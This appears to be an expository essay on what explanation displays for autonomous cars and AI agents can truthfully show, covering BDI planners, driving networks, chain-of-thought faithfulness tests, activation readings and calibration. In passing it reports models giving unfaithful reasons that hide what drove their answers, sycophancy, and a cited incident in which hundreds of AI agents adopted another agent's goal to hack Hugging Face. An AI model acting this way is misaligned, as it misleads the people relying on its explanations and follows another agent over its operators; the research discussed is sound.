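2. A belief-desire-intention program stores such things as separate items, which a display can copy.
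3. A trained neural network stores weights, the numbers that training adjusts. No weight carries a label such as "goal" or "reason".
4. For a learned system, someone therefore has to infer or construct what the display shows, and the result can misdescribe the system.

Misdescribing the system is different from making a mistake about the world. Suppose a car brakes because its program classified a shadow as a pedestrian. The message "Pedestrian ahead" is then false, but it accurately reports what the program detected and why the car braked. If the car had braked because the road narrowed, the same message would give the wrong reason for braking, even if a pedestrian happened to be there.

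### What a belief-desire-intention program stores

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes a program that stores its beliefs, desires and intentions where other software can query them. On each cycle, the program reads a queue of events, lists its options and adds the ones it selects to its intentions. It then carries out any action that is due, takes in new events, and drops goals that it has achieved or can no longer achieve.

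Users write the plans in advance, specifying each plan's steps, the event that triggers it and the conditions that must hold before it can start. In OASIS, an air traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, one agent calculated the landing order and kept to it until its information indicated that every aircraft had landed, or that the next one could not arrive at its assigned time. A display could truthfully give the reason for a new landing order, because the program must check for that reason before changing the order.

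Rao and Georgeff wrote that a system can be described in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions even if it doesn't store them separately. They chose to store them separately partly because this helps when a system has to communicate with people.

Some current robots follow the same pattern. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) represents a robot as

*M* = ⟨*S*, *B*, *G*, Π⟩

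where *S* is the set of possible states, *B* the robot's current beliefs, *G* its goals and Π its library of plan templates. None of the four is a forecast. Rao and Georgeff's practical version similarly stores beliefs only about the current state of the world. Even a belief-desire-intention program therefore needs an additional component to predict outcomes before it can fill Level 3.

Chen and colleagues used the BDI model framework as one of several sources for the SAT model, and their IMPACT example already included machine learning. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) therefore overstate the connection in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* when they write that the SAT model "depends on the BDI model framework". But Chen and colleagues also wrote that Level 2 displays are "based on a constraint-driven reasoning process". This describes their squad robot, whose display presents constraints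 generated by a goal-reasoning program. For IMPACT, the constraints they listed at Level 2, such as fuel and vehicle speed, would not explain what the machine-learning component had contributed to a plan.

### One braking car, five designs

Suppose a car brakes sharply on a clear, straight road and its passenger can't see why. The explanation the car could truthfully display depends on its design.

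In a fully rule-based car, programmers write the rules for interpreting sensor data as well as the rules for driving. After the car stops, its log might contain an object 30 metres ahead, the goal of keeping a safe distance and the rule that triggered the stop. A display can copy all of these, along with any forecast the planner calculated, such as a collision in two seconds without braking. Even if the "object" was a radar reflection from a metal sign, the log would correctly show what the program had registered.

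A second design combines learned perception with a rule-based planner. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) treats this design as the classical one. Its log might contain "pedestrian, 80% confidence", followed by the rule for pedestrians. Engineers could then trace the braking back to the detection, but they would still have to infer why the network classified a shadow as a pedestrian.

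In an end-to-end network, training shapes the whole process from camera image to driving path. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that this removes the clear interfaces that let engineers test each part separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that receives an image from a front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction to go left, right or straight. The network proposes several paths, scores each one and selects the path with the lowest score. A display can show the route instruction and the chosen path, which are Level 1 information, but the score is a single number and does not explain why the car brakes.

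Some end-to-end networks also produce a map of occupied space or predict how other road users will move. Gagvani and colleagues note that these outputs do not identify which internal features led the network to choose its path. A display could show a pedestrian the network had detected when the car was actually braking for something else.

The cause of a stop may not be in the image. When Gagvani and colleagues gave their network different combinations of images, route instructions and past motion, the image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features they extracted, and the image in combination with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from the route instruction and past motion, without the image. These figures are only indirect evidence about stops, because they describe internal features rather than braking, and they depend on the combinations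 tested.

Whether an end-to-end network can fill Level 3 depends on what its engineers trained it to predict. Motzkus and Bernhard describe networks that estimate a score for each possible path, based on whether it avoids collisions, stays on the drivable area, obeys traffic lights and makes progress. If the network outputs a separate score for each of these, a display could report that continuing scored badly for collisions and braking scored well. This would be the system's own forecast and part of the reason for its choice, but would not show what in the scene made a collision seem likely.

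In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, meaning which action to take in each situation, by trial and error. During training it receives rewards, perhaps for progress, and penalties, perhaps for crashes. The policy may choose one action at a time, so a display can show "braking" but may have no plan to show for the next five seconds. Sado and colleagues write that such agents generally do not plan, and that the rationale for their choices is lost by the end of training.

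Some learned systems do plan, however. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that formed plans inside its network. The researchers inferred these plans from the network's activity and could steer the agent into carrying out a different plan by changing that activity.

Many reinforcement-learning programs also estimate the total reward that an action will bring:

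*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, and the *r* terms are the rewards at successive steps. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A display can copy the estimate, but the estimate predicts only total points and doesn't identify the events behind them. Leaving *γ* aside, a 1% chance of a crash with a 1,000-point penalty lowers the estimate by 10, the same as a certain delay with a 10-point penalty, and the passenger would want to know which of the two the car was avoiding.

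*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) took its definition of transparency from Chen and colleagues and applied it to a program that played *Ms. Pac-Man*. The researchers hid objects on the screen one at a time, recorded how much the program's estimate changed, and made maps showing how much each object mattered. Forty people watched clips of play and, after each one, judged whether a set of maps came from it. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps provide some of the information needed for Level 2, but they show only which objects affected an estimate, so a person still has to work out the reason for the move.

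A language-model agent works from written instructions and can write out its reasoning before it acts. If it wrote "possible pedestrian, slowing down", a display could copy the words exactly, but they might not describe what caused the braking. When Atakishiyev and colleagues tested the model LLaVA, it readily gave reasons for turns that had never happened.

The table shows what a display could copy directly, what someone would have to infer and what would be missing.

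| Design | Level 1: action, plan and goal | Level 2: reasons | Level 3: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner | Direct reading | Direct reading | Direct reading if the planner calculates outcomes, otherwise none |
| Learned perception with a written planner | Direct reading | Direct reading of the rule and the detection, inference for why the network made that detection | Direct reading if the planner calculates outcomes, otherwise none |
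| End-to-end driving network | Direct reading of the path and route instruction, inference for any other goal | Mostly inference | Direct reading of any separate scores for outcomes, otherwise none |
| Reinforcement-learning policy | Direct reading of the current action, inference for the goal and any plan | Inference | Direct reading of expected reward if the program estimates it, no forecast of particular events |
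| Language-model agent | Direct reading of the action, prompt and written plan, inference for the goal it pursues | Direct reading of the written reason, inference for whether it caused the action | Direct reading of a written forecast, inference for whether it affected the action |

For the learned systems, Level 1 combines the current action, which is easy to read in every design, with the goal, which someone may have to infer. Sanneman and Shah move goals to Level 2. This suits these systems better because the reasons at Level 2 also need inference.

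### Can people work out the goal from behaviour?

It may not be necessary to look inside the machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) considers this approach increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, for example, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. But the paper also invites mathematicians to look for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough for researchers to measure them.

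An observer can often work out an agent's beliefs, goals or actions from the other two. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals of AI systems. A car might brake because it has registered a pedestrian and aims to avoid collisions, or because it has registered a lower speed limit and aims to obey it. The passenger sees the same braking in both cases, so seeing the car brake once without an explanation is too little evidence to tell which reason is right.

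More observations help. If the car brakes at dark patches on many roads but never where the light is even, engineers can predict that it will brake at the next dark patch. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, agree that attributing beliefs and goals is the natural way to predict an agent, but they also derived mathematical limits on what past behaviour can reveal about its actions in new situations.

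Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure objectively whether a system pursues a goal. In one of their examples, the behaviour of a mouse wandering through a maze with no cheese would look the same whether or not it was after cheese. Similarly, on an empty road, a car that avoids pedestrians may drive like one that ignores them.

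It can also be unclear how specific a goal is. A car might avoid pedestrians, all moving objects, or anything dark and upright, and a hundred stops might fit all three descriptions. If all three predict the same behaviour on the roads the car uses, a display that shows "avoids obstacles" may be specific enough for a passenger. But they predict different responses to a shadow, and a shadow may be what caused the unexplained stop. Attributing goals therefore works better for describing how a car usually behaves than for explaining why it has just braked.

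### Does a reward or a prompt settle the goal?

Designers could instead display the goal they gave the system, either in a reward function (the rule that awards points during training) or in a prompt. This would show what the designers wanted, but the trained system may behave differently. If dark patches often came before collisions in training, a car could learn to brake at every dark patch, even though its reward function covers collisions and not dark patches.

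Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested an agent whose prompt told it to reach a particular square in a grid. When the agent needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The agent reached the square in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

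A display that repeated the prompt would have correctly shown the agent's destination but not its attraction to the key. This attraction may not be a second goal. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, so the agent may have treated the key as part of the task. Arghal and colleagues say there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such agents, and they argue for examining a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

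An agent can also take on a goal from a source other than its operator. *Math for AI safety* cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal supplied by another AI agent, which was to hack Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A display that showed only the operator's original instructions would have omitted the goal those agents were pursuing.

### Keeping a planner that people can read

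Engineers can avoid much of the problem by keeping an explicit planner. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), a belief-desire-intention program makes the system's decisions using plans that users define. A separate explainer uses the program's record of which events trigger which plans. To explain why the system would not do something in the future, the explainer reruns the program's reasoning to check whether the goal is feasible. The rerun can supply part of the forecast that the stored beliefs, goals and plans lack.

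The same design should work for a system that learns new plans, as long as the explainer can read the store of plans. The levels are harder to apply when the results of training are stored in weights instead of in plans that the program looks up.

Keeping a written planner is a good answer for many robots, including the meat-cutting robot whose program stores each cut before the knife moves, but it is becoming less useful for cars. Gagvani and colleagues describe a shift over the past decade from separate, handcrafted modules to networks that learn the whole driving task, and note that companies such as Wayve are deploying these networks on public streets. A written planner also does not solve the perception problem, since it may still respond to a false pedestrian reported by a trained network.

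### Levels as a list of what people need

One can also defend the levels as an account of what people need to know, without claiming that they describe the inside of the machine. A passenger whose car brakes for no visible reason wants to know what it is doing, why, and what will happen next, whether written rules or learned weights control the brakes. Chen and colleagues described their levels as "transparency requirements", and Sanneman and Shah based theirs on what people need to know for their tasks.

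This is a good reason to keep the levels as a checklist, but the information people need may not be available. Level 2 is for the agent's own reasoning, so a plausible explanation from a separate program does not qualify, even if the passenger finds it helpful.

Such a story may also fail to meet the passenger's need. If RoboLeader had given fog as the reason for a detour it actually proposed because of a map fault, operators who compared the fog report with messages from command would have checked the wrong thing.

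A designer who treats the levels as human needs must therefore be willing to leave a level empty. The message "Braking. Cause unknown." is less satisfying than one about a pedestrian, but it does not give the passenger a false reason to trust the car. In a car that requires supervision, it could also prompt the driver to watch the road. A display template that requires a reason would encourage designers to supply a plausible one.

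### The 2018 dynamic model

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* cites the growing use of machine learning since 2014 as one reason the SAT researchers expanded their model. The expanded version, the dynamic SAT model, adds teamwork and two-way communication. According to the paper, it is most relevant to agents that can learn from human input, or at least understand it.

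The new model connects an agent's goals and actions, its reasoning and its projections, so that a change in one can alter the others. In the paper's example, an imaginary vehicle has to visit a tree and a sign. When the vehicle chooses the tree, its forecast changes to include arriving there, and its reasoning focuses on the constraints along that route. It meets an obstruction, which it later takes into account when planning its trip to the sign. On that trip it gets stuck in mud. Its progress no longer matches its forecast, so it adopts the goal of getting out.

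A human teammate can intervene at any point by commenting on the plan, questioning the reasoning or correcting the forecast. The person and the agent also tell each other about their roles and their contributions to shared tasks. This lets the person ask for the information they need, which the researchers hoped would prevent the overload they saw in the RoboLeader experiment.

For agents that use machine learning, the paper suggests that people's behaviour and reasoning can improve the agent's model of the world, and that a transparent agent would help people see what information to give it next. It also cites a 2015 study by Zhou and Chen in which operators monitored an agent better when displays detailed how its machine-learning algorithms worked. However, the paper does not explain how a designer would get Level 2 reasons out of a learned system.

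The paper's examples do not fill the gap either, because none of them required anyone to infer a reason from a network's weights. The imaginary vehicle learns from experience, but it learns an explicit fact about an obstruction. The squad robot has a goal-reasoning program, and the planner experiments used a simulated agent that researchers could reconfigure to convey different levels of information.

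Two-way communication also demands more of the machine. The paper says that people should be able to fine-tune each SAT component, to correct the agent's understanding or give it new information. Suppose the passenger in the braking car says, "That's only a shadow." If the car has a hand-written planner, it can remove the false pedestrian from its list of objects and cancel the stop. An end-to-end network may have no such list. Engineers could retrain it, or they could try to infer which internal features responded to the shadow and adjust those. A language-model agent could reply that it understood the correction, but the passenger wouldn't know whether its driving had changed until the car encountered another shadow.

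## What can a learned system truthfully show at each level?

Designers can copy some of what a display shows from the learned system's outputs, but they have to infer the rest. Either way, they need a test that could prove the display wrong, and the test differs by level. A displayed path should match the car's later movement, a reason should match what produced the decision, and a forecast should match what happens afterwards.

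### Level 1: objects, paths and plans

Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, can supply most of the information for Level 1. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and text and produces text and a driving path. It can draw boxes around objects, name a manoeuvre such as yielding, and predict the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds.

Engineers test the boxes by comparing them with reference boxes. They divide the area two boxes share by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. If two boxes of 10 square centimetres each overlap by 8 square centimetres, they cover 12 in total and score 8 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.67. Alpamayo 2 Super scores 0.71, compared with 0.17 for Qwen3-VL 32B, a general-purpose model.

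The usual measure of error for a predicted path is the average distance between its points and those of a recorded drive. Alpamayo 2 Super's error was 0.911 metres across 1,434 difficult scenes. This version of the measure uses only the closest of six predicted paths, though a car can follow only one.

A low error shows that the model's path resembles the recorded one, but it doesn't show that a display of the path is truthful. The display is truthful if the car then follows the path shown, even if the path is bad. For example, if the car is about to swerve for no good reason, a truthful display shows the swerve.

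In NVIDIA's example code, a developer gets the boxes by asking the model a question and gets the path from a separate run. A box around a pedestrian therefore shows that the model can find the pedestrian when asked, but does not show whether the pedestrian affected the path. The named manoeuvre also comes from its own run, so the model could produce "yield" in one run and a path that does not yield in another. NVIDIA suggests checking the path against the manoeuvre but does not report how often they agree.

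If a language-model agent writes a plan before it starts work, a log of its actions shows whether it kept to the plan. A stricter test is to edit a step of the plan and see whether the agent's actions change. If they don't, the agent may not be working from the displayed plan.

A network can also have a plan without outputting it, like the agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers could redirect that agent by altering its internal activity. This is stronger evidence than a match between a plan and later behaviour because it shows that the plan helped cause the behaviour. A display could in principle show such a plan, but only after researchers had found it in that particular network, and a driving network may not contain one.

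### Level 2: faithful explanations

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg defined a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes this definition and gives two ways written reasoning can be unfaithful. The text can include something that was not part of the model's reasoning, or leave out something that mattered to the answer.

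Suppose a car slows because the vehicle ahead is braking and the road is wet. The message "Slowing for the school sign" is false if the sign had no influence, and "Slowing for the vehicle ahead" is incomplete if the car would have kept its speed on a dry road. Both messages could sound sensible to a passenger who can see the sign and the other vehicle.

The timing of an explanation is no guide to whether it is true. A post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision, can be faithful if the method correctly identifies what caused the decision. A reason that a model writes before it acts can be unfaithful if the action depends on something else.

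### Hiding or changing part of the scene

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output. One method is to hide objects one at a time, as in the *Ms. Pac-Man* experiment. Suppose a network's score for braking is 0.9, and it falls to 0.3 when engineers cover a shadow but only to 0.88 when they cover an equally large patch of road. The shadow then seems to have contributed much more to the score than the patch did.

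To test a whole map of important regions, engineers can remove the regions it ranks highest and compare the effect with that of removing random regions of the same size. If the effects are similar, the map does a poor job of identifying which regions influenced the network's decision. Even an accurate map can't show a passenger whether the network treated the shadow as a person, a hole or an obstacle.

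A counterfactual explanation, such as "The car would not have braked without the shadow", is easier to test, because engineers can remove the shadow and run the network again. The statement can be true even if nobody knows how the network processed the shadow. It applies only to that scene, though, and another change might also have prevented the braking.

Both methods depend on realistic edits. A grey rectangle over a vehicle may affect a network because the rectangle looks strange. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared three programs that fill in the background behind a removed object. Five people rated the results, and the best program averaged 4.61 out of 5. It also removed traces such as shadows and reflections, which could otherwise lead the network to respond as if the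 object were still there.

### Tests of written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether these steps are faithful by changing the question or the steps and checking what happens to the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several of these tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes another, in which researchers change the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning.

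| What researchers change | Result that counts against the written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Add a hint to the question | The hint changes the answer, but the reasoning does not mention it |
| Ask for an answer without reasoning | The answer stays the same |
| Insert a mistake into the reasoning | The answer stays the same |
| Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning | The answer changes |
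| Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler | The answer stays the same |
| Change the factor that the reasoning called decisive | The answer does not change as the reasoning implies |

Models fail these tests often enough that a display cannot truthfully present written reasoning as a direct record of the decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models often followed a hint without mentioning it. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning in language models, models given the correct answer as a hint often invented a derivation for it. Models also sometimes wrote down a mistaken step, corrected it internally and gave the right answer without correcting the text.

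A 2026 experiment cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that models often kept writing out reasoning long after their answer was fixed. A display that presented the last paragraph of that reasoning as the cause of the answer would be wrong about when the answer was fixed.

No single test can establish whether an explanation is faithful, as Manalu and colleagues also caution. If a model gives the same answer without its reasoning, the reasoning was unnecessary, but that reasoning could still describe the considerations that led to the answer. If a model gives the same answer after a mistake is inserted into its reasoning, it may have detected the mistake.

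Faithfulness varies with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training. The study used only hints about which answer the user preferred, so the advantage may not extend to other influences. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites 2025 findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. The steps a model writes out in a long calculation may therefore reflect its decision more accurately than the reasons it gives for a choice it could have made immediately.

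Research summaries differ on the effect of model size. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that larger models were generally more faithful, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports evidence that the problem was worse in larger models. A designer shouldn't assume that a more capable model gives more faithful reasons.

### Driving models that give reasons

Researchers can compare a vision-language-action model's stated reason with its physical movement. Manalu and colleagues did this with AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They took scenes in which a model's reasoning committed it to moving left or right and checked on which side its predicted path ended.

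| Model and set of scenes | Paths that matched the stated direction | Median sideways distance between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | Not reported |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

For the two Alpamayo models, the stated direction was about as informative as a coin toss. But the test may exaggerate the problem, because many of the stated movements could be small, such as Alpamayo-1.5's "nudge right" to pass a stopped truck. If a car nudges right on a road that bends left, its path can still end on the left, and the test would count that as a contradiction.

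AutoVLA's high agreement doesn't prove that its reasons caused its paths either. The model also receives a driving instruction, which could produce both the words and the movement. To separate these possibilities, Manalu and colleagues kept the images the same, edited the model's reasoning and had the model predict a new path. They measured the effect of each edit as

effect of edit = (change in path after the edit) − (change in path after a harmless rewording)

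The subtraction matters because a model may react to any unfamiliar wording. The effect was then compared with the change caused by blanking the cameras.

Changing the decision's meaning moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres, 19.5% as much as blanking the cameras. This was the largest effect of changed meaning for any of the models. Deleting AutoVLA's and ORION's reasoning or replacing it with filler affected them more than most changes to its meaning did. Changing the decision's meaning affected ORION no more than a harmless rewording did.

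An effect of 19.5% is not negligible, since the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path moved by about 2.1 metres. A good driving model should also ignore some of these edits, such as text saying that the road is clear when the cameras show a pedestrian. But a model that can do this is using information that bypasses its written reasons, so those reasons may not fully explain its driving.

*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) explains that, in the Alpamayo models, the part that generates the path reads the internal state left by the reasoning part, which includes information about the scene as well as the words. The path can therefore depend on something in the image that the text never mentions.

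Manalu and colleagues also removed objects that the models had named as reasons. The new reasoning consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in that reasoning. They give examples of this failure but do not report how often it occurred.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found an even weaker connection in Alpamayo-1.5. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with text that called for conflicting behaviour, its path did not change. They tried this on only one scene, so Manalu and colleagues' test on 349 events, which found that the words have some influence, is better evidence.

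### Can training make the reasons match?

NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. Manalu and colleagues say that the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had not received this training. Alpamayo-1.5 had received reinforcement learning, but it matched its stated direction no more often than that version did.

A model can learn to drive better without giving better reasons for its driving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "functional" reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning. The study compared Alpamayo models on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The driving paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

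They then trained a driving model to keep five pairs of items consistent:

- the scene and the model's description of it
- the description and the reason for the manoeuvre
- the reason and the named manoeuvre
- the named manoeuvre and the path
- the reason and the path

A separate model, Pinocchio, evaluated each pair and rewarded consistency during training. On roads in Germany, 61.4% of the explanations passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% when training rewarded only accurate paths. With other training methods, between 25.0% and 57.5% passed. But the path error was slightly larger with Pinocchio, at 4.32 metres instead of 4.17.

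The improvement may be partly specific to the judge, because Google's Gemini model both produced the labels used to train Pinocchio and scored the final explanations. Training could have taught the driving model to satisfy Gemini's standards. In a sample of 100 explanations, Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair.

Foutter and colleagues also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model's reasoning and path were both appropriate in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. This difference is weak evidence that their model is better. The low scores are more informative, because a passenger would most want a true explanation when a hazard is unusual.

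Under Foutter and colleagues' definition, passing all five checks is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could choose its path in some other way and still write a consistent explanation. *Commit2Drive* (2026) is stricter and treats the model's stated decision as a commitment that constrains its path. If this constraint works, "slowing down" becomes a reliable Level 1 message. The constraint would not guarantee the Level 2 reason, because the model could commit to slowing down for a different reason from the one it gives.

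### Readings of internal activity

Another approach is to look for reasons in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) did this for six chatbot traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

For each trait, they instructed the model to show it in some conversations and its opposite in others, using 40 questions and five pairs of instructions. This produced 400 responses. After discarding responses that did not show the intended trait, they averaged the activations for each side and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, *v*, that points in the trait's direction. They scored a new message with

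*s* = (*a* · *v*) ÷ ‖*v*‖²

where *a* is the model's activation just before it replies and ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*. A score of 0.5 means that the activation extends half as far in that direction as the difference between the two averages. Karny and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that people could compare traits.

The readings were tested with instructions that called for each trait at levels from 1 to 10. For every trait, a straight line relating the requested level to the reading accounted for at least 90% of the variation. This shows that the readings track a trait when the instructions openly ask for it, but not that they detect a trait the model's text conceals, which is the main reason to look inside the model.

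Messages designed to make a helpful assistant more sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06, whereas messages designed to make it more empathetic raised its empathy score by 0.66. The sycophancy messages may have had little effect on the assistant, or the score may have missed some of the increase.

A trait reading also does not show why a model gave a particular answer. A high sycophancy score before a reply, for example, does not prove that sycophancy caused the reply. To test that, researchers would have to reduce the activity in the sycophantic direction and see whether the answer changed. Engineers could test a car the same way, by suppressing activity that seems to represent a pedestrian and checking whether the car still brakes.

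### Level 3: forecasts

Forecasts are easier to test than reasons because engineers can compare a forecast with what later happens. If a car predicts that a cyclist will be two metres further left in three seconds, engineers can measure the error three seconds later.

Forecasts that depend on the car's own actions, such as "The vehicle behind will let us in," are harder to check on recordings. If the car changes lanes in a test, the other vehicles carry on as they did in the recording, although real drivers might brake or make room. NVIDIA therefore also tests Alpamayo 2 Super in a simulator that applies the model's actions and shows it the results.

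Sanneman and Shah's SAFE-AI framework also puts what the system would do under different conditions at Level 3. Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about the causes of a car's behaviour, including whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with an expected 45.8% from guessing. Four models did worse than guessing, though the researchers counted any answer they could not parse as wrong.

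How well a model answered these questions was almost unrelated to how accurate its path was in the original scene (*r* = −0.1). With only 13 models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, a passenger has no reason to assume that a car drives well because it explains traffic well, or the reverse.

The researchers also asked the models for paths in the imagined scenes and compared them with reference paths. Many models barely changed the original path or changed it too much. The reference paths show what a car should do, so they can't establish what a particular model would do. To test whether "I would stop if the light turned red" is true of a car, engineers would need to change the light and see whether that car stops.

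### When 90% confidence means 75%

Level 3 also includes uncertainty, often shown as a percentage. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Suppose a car reports 90% confidence in each of 200 manoeuvres and completes 150 of them successfully. At 90%, it should have succeeded about 180 times. Its actual rate was

150 ÷ 200 = 75%

so it was overconfident by 15 percentage points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, since the margin of error for 200 manoeuvres is about six points either way.

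Engineers can correct this without retraining the network. A common method, temperature scaling, converts each confidence *p* into a score *z*, divides the score by a number *T*, and converts it back:

*z* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*z*/*T*))

For a confidence of 90%, *z* = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Lowering the confidence to 75% requires a score of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so *T* = 2. The same *T* lowers 99% to about 91% and 60% to about 55%. In practice, engineers choose the *T* that best fits a range of confidence levels, using results kept out of the network's training.

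The correction can fail in unfamiliar conditions because it assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. Suppose 150 of the 200 manoeuvres took place in clear weather and 135 of those succeeded, while only 15 of the 50 in fog did.

| Conditions | Manoeuvres | Successes | Actual rate | Original confidence | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 150 | 135 | 90% | 90% | 75% |
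| Fog | 50 | 15 | 30% | 90% | 75% |
| All | 200 | 150 | 75% | 90% | 75% |

The corrected figure is right on average but wrong in both kinds of weather. On a foggy day, the car would show 75% but succeed 30% of the time. No value of *T* can fix this, because the car's uncorrected confidence is the same in both conditions and the formula always gives the same output for the same input.

Engineers could correct the confidence figure separately for fog, but only if they had results from fog. For conditions they have never tested, the car would have to detect that the scene is unfamiliar and warn the driver or withhold the percentage. The figure also has to vary to be useful. If the car always showed 75%, the figure might be perfectly calibrated over a year but would never help the driver decide when to take over.

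### Do these displays help people?

Karny and colleagues tested their activation readings with 246 people, who each had two 10-minute conversations with a small language model. Nobody saw readings during the first conversation. In the second, 81 people saw none, 85 saw a chart of the model's traits at the start, and 80 saw a chart that updated after every message, with a history of each trait and alerts about the largest changes. Participants then rated the model on the six traits.

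People who saw either display gave ratings 0.36 standard deviations closer to the model's average readings than people who saw no display. The changing display did better than the fixed one by 0.32 standard deviations (*p* = 0.037). Only people without a display became more confident in their ability to predict the model.

The main weakness is that Karny and colleagues scored participants' ratings against the same readings that the display showed. Participants who saw the display could learn what its readings usually looked like, and the others could not. Karny and colleagues argue that participants could not simply copy an answer because they had to judge the whole conversation, but that does not remove this advantage. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn from an activation display, but it does not show that they judged the chatbot's actual behaviour better.

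For example, one participant ignored the display and rated a chatbot that gave advice about making friends as highly empathetic. The chatbot's empathy reading was negative throughout, so the rating counted as a large error. The reading may have detected something hidden by the friendly text, or the participant may have been right about the chatbot. A fairer test would use a standard that doesn't depend on the readings, such as whether people notice when a chatbot gives them harmful or dishonest advice.

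Displaying a written plan has weaker support. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenHands, an agent that writes software. In one comparison, the agent either showed no plan or, for complex jobs, listed its tasks and updated the list as it worked. Users could rate the work out of five stars.

Satisfaction was 5.3% higher with the plan when measured only by users' own ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only about 5% of sessions in the wider study received a rating, so Chen, Malhotra and colleagues added ratings predicted by a machine-learning model. The estimated benefit then fell to 3.1% and became significant.

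That significance is doubtful. The predictions correlated with real ratings at only 0.29. At that accuracy, the method should narrow the margin of error by about 4%, but the reported margin was about 69% narrower. The difference in the number of ratings used could explain some of that gap, but not most of it.

The paper also reports that the agent without a plan was 12.8% more likely to misunderstand users, but its detailed results show misunderstandings in 27.7% of rated sessions without a plan and 22.2% with one, a difference that was not significant. Making a plan may have improved the agent's work even if no one read it. Isolating the effect of transparency would require both agents to make a plan but only one to show it.

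Neither experiment tested whether people could catch a false explanation. In some of the earlier research that Karny and colleagues cite, unfaithful explanations still raised people's trust. In other research they cite, trust depended more on whether people agreed with an answer than on the quality of the reasoning behind it.

Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built systems of several cooperating language-model agents. These builders wanted developers to have detailed records of what each agent knew and did. They wanted users to have simpler summaries and clear statements of what the system could not do, and auditors to be able to trace how the system had used data.

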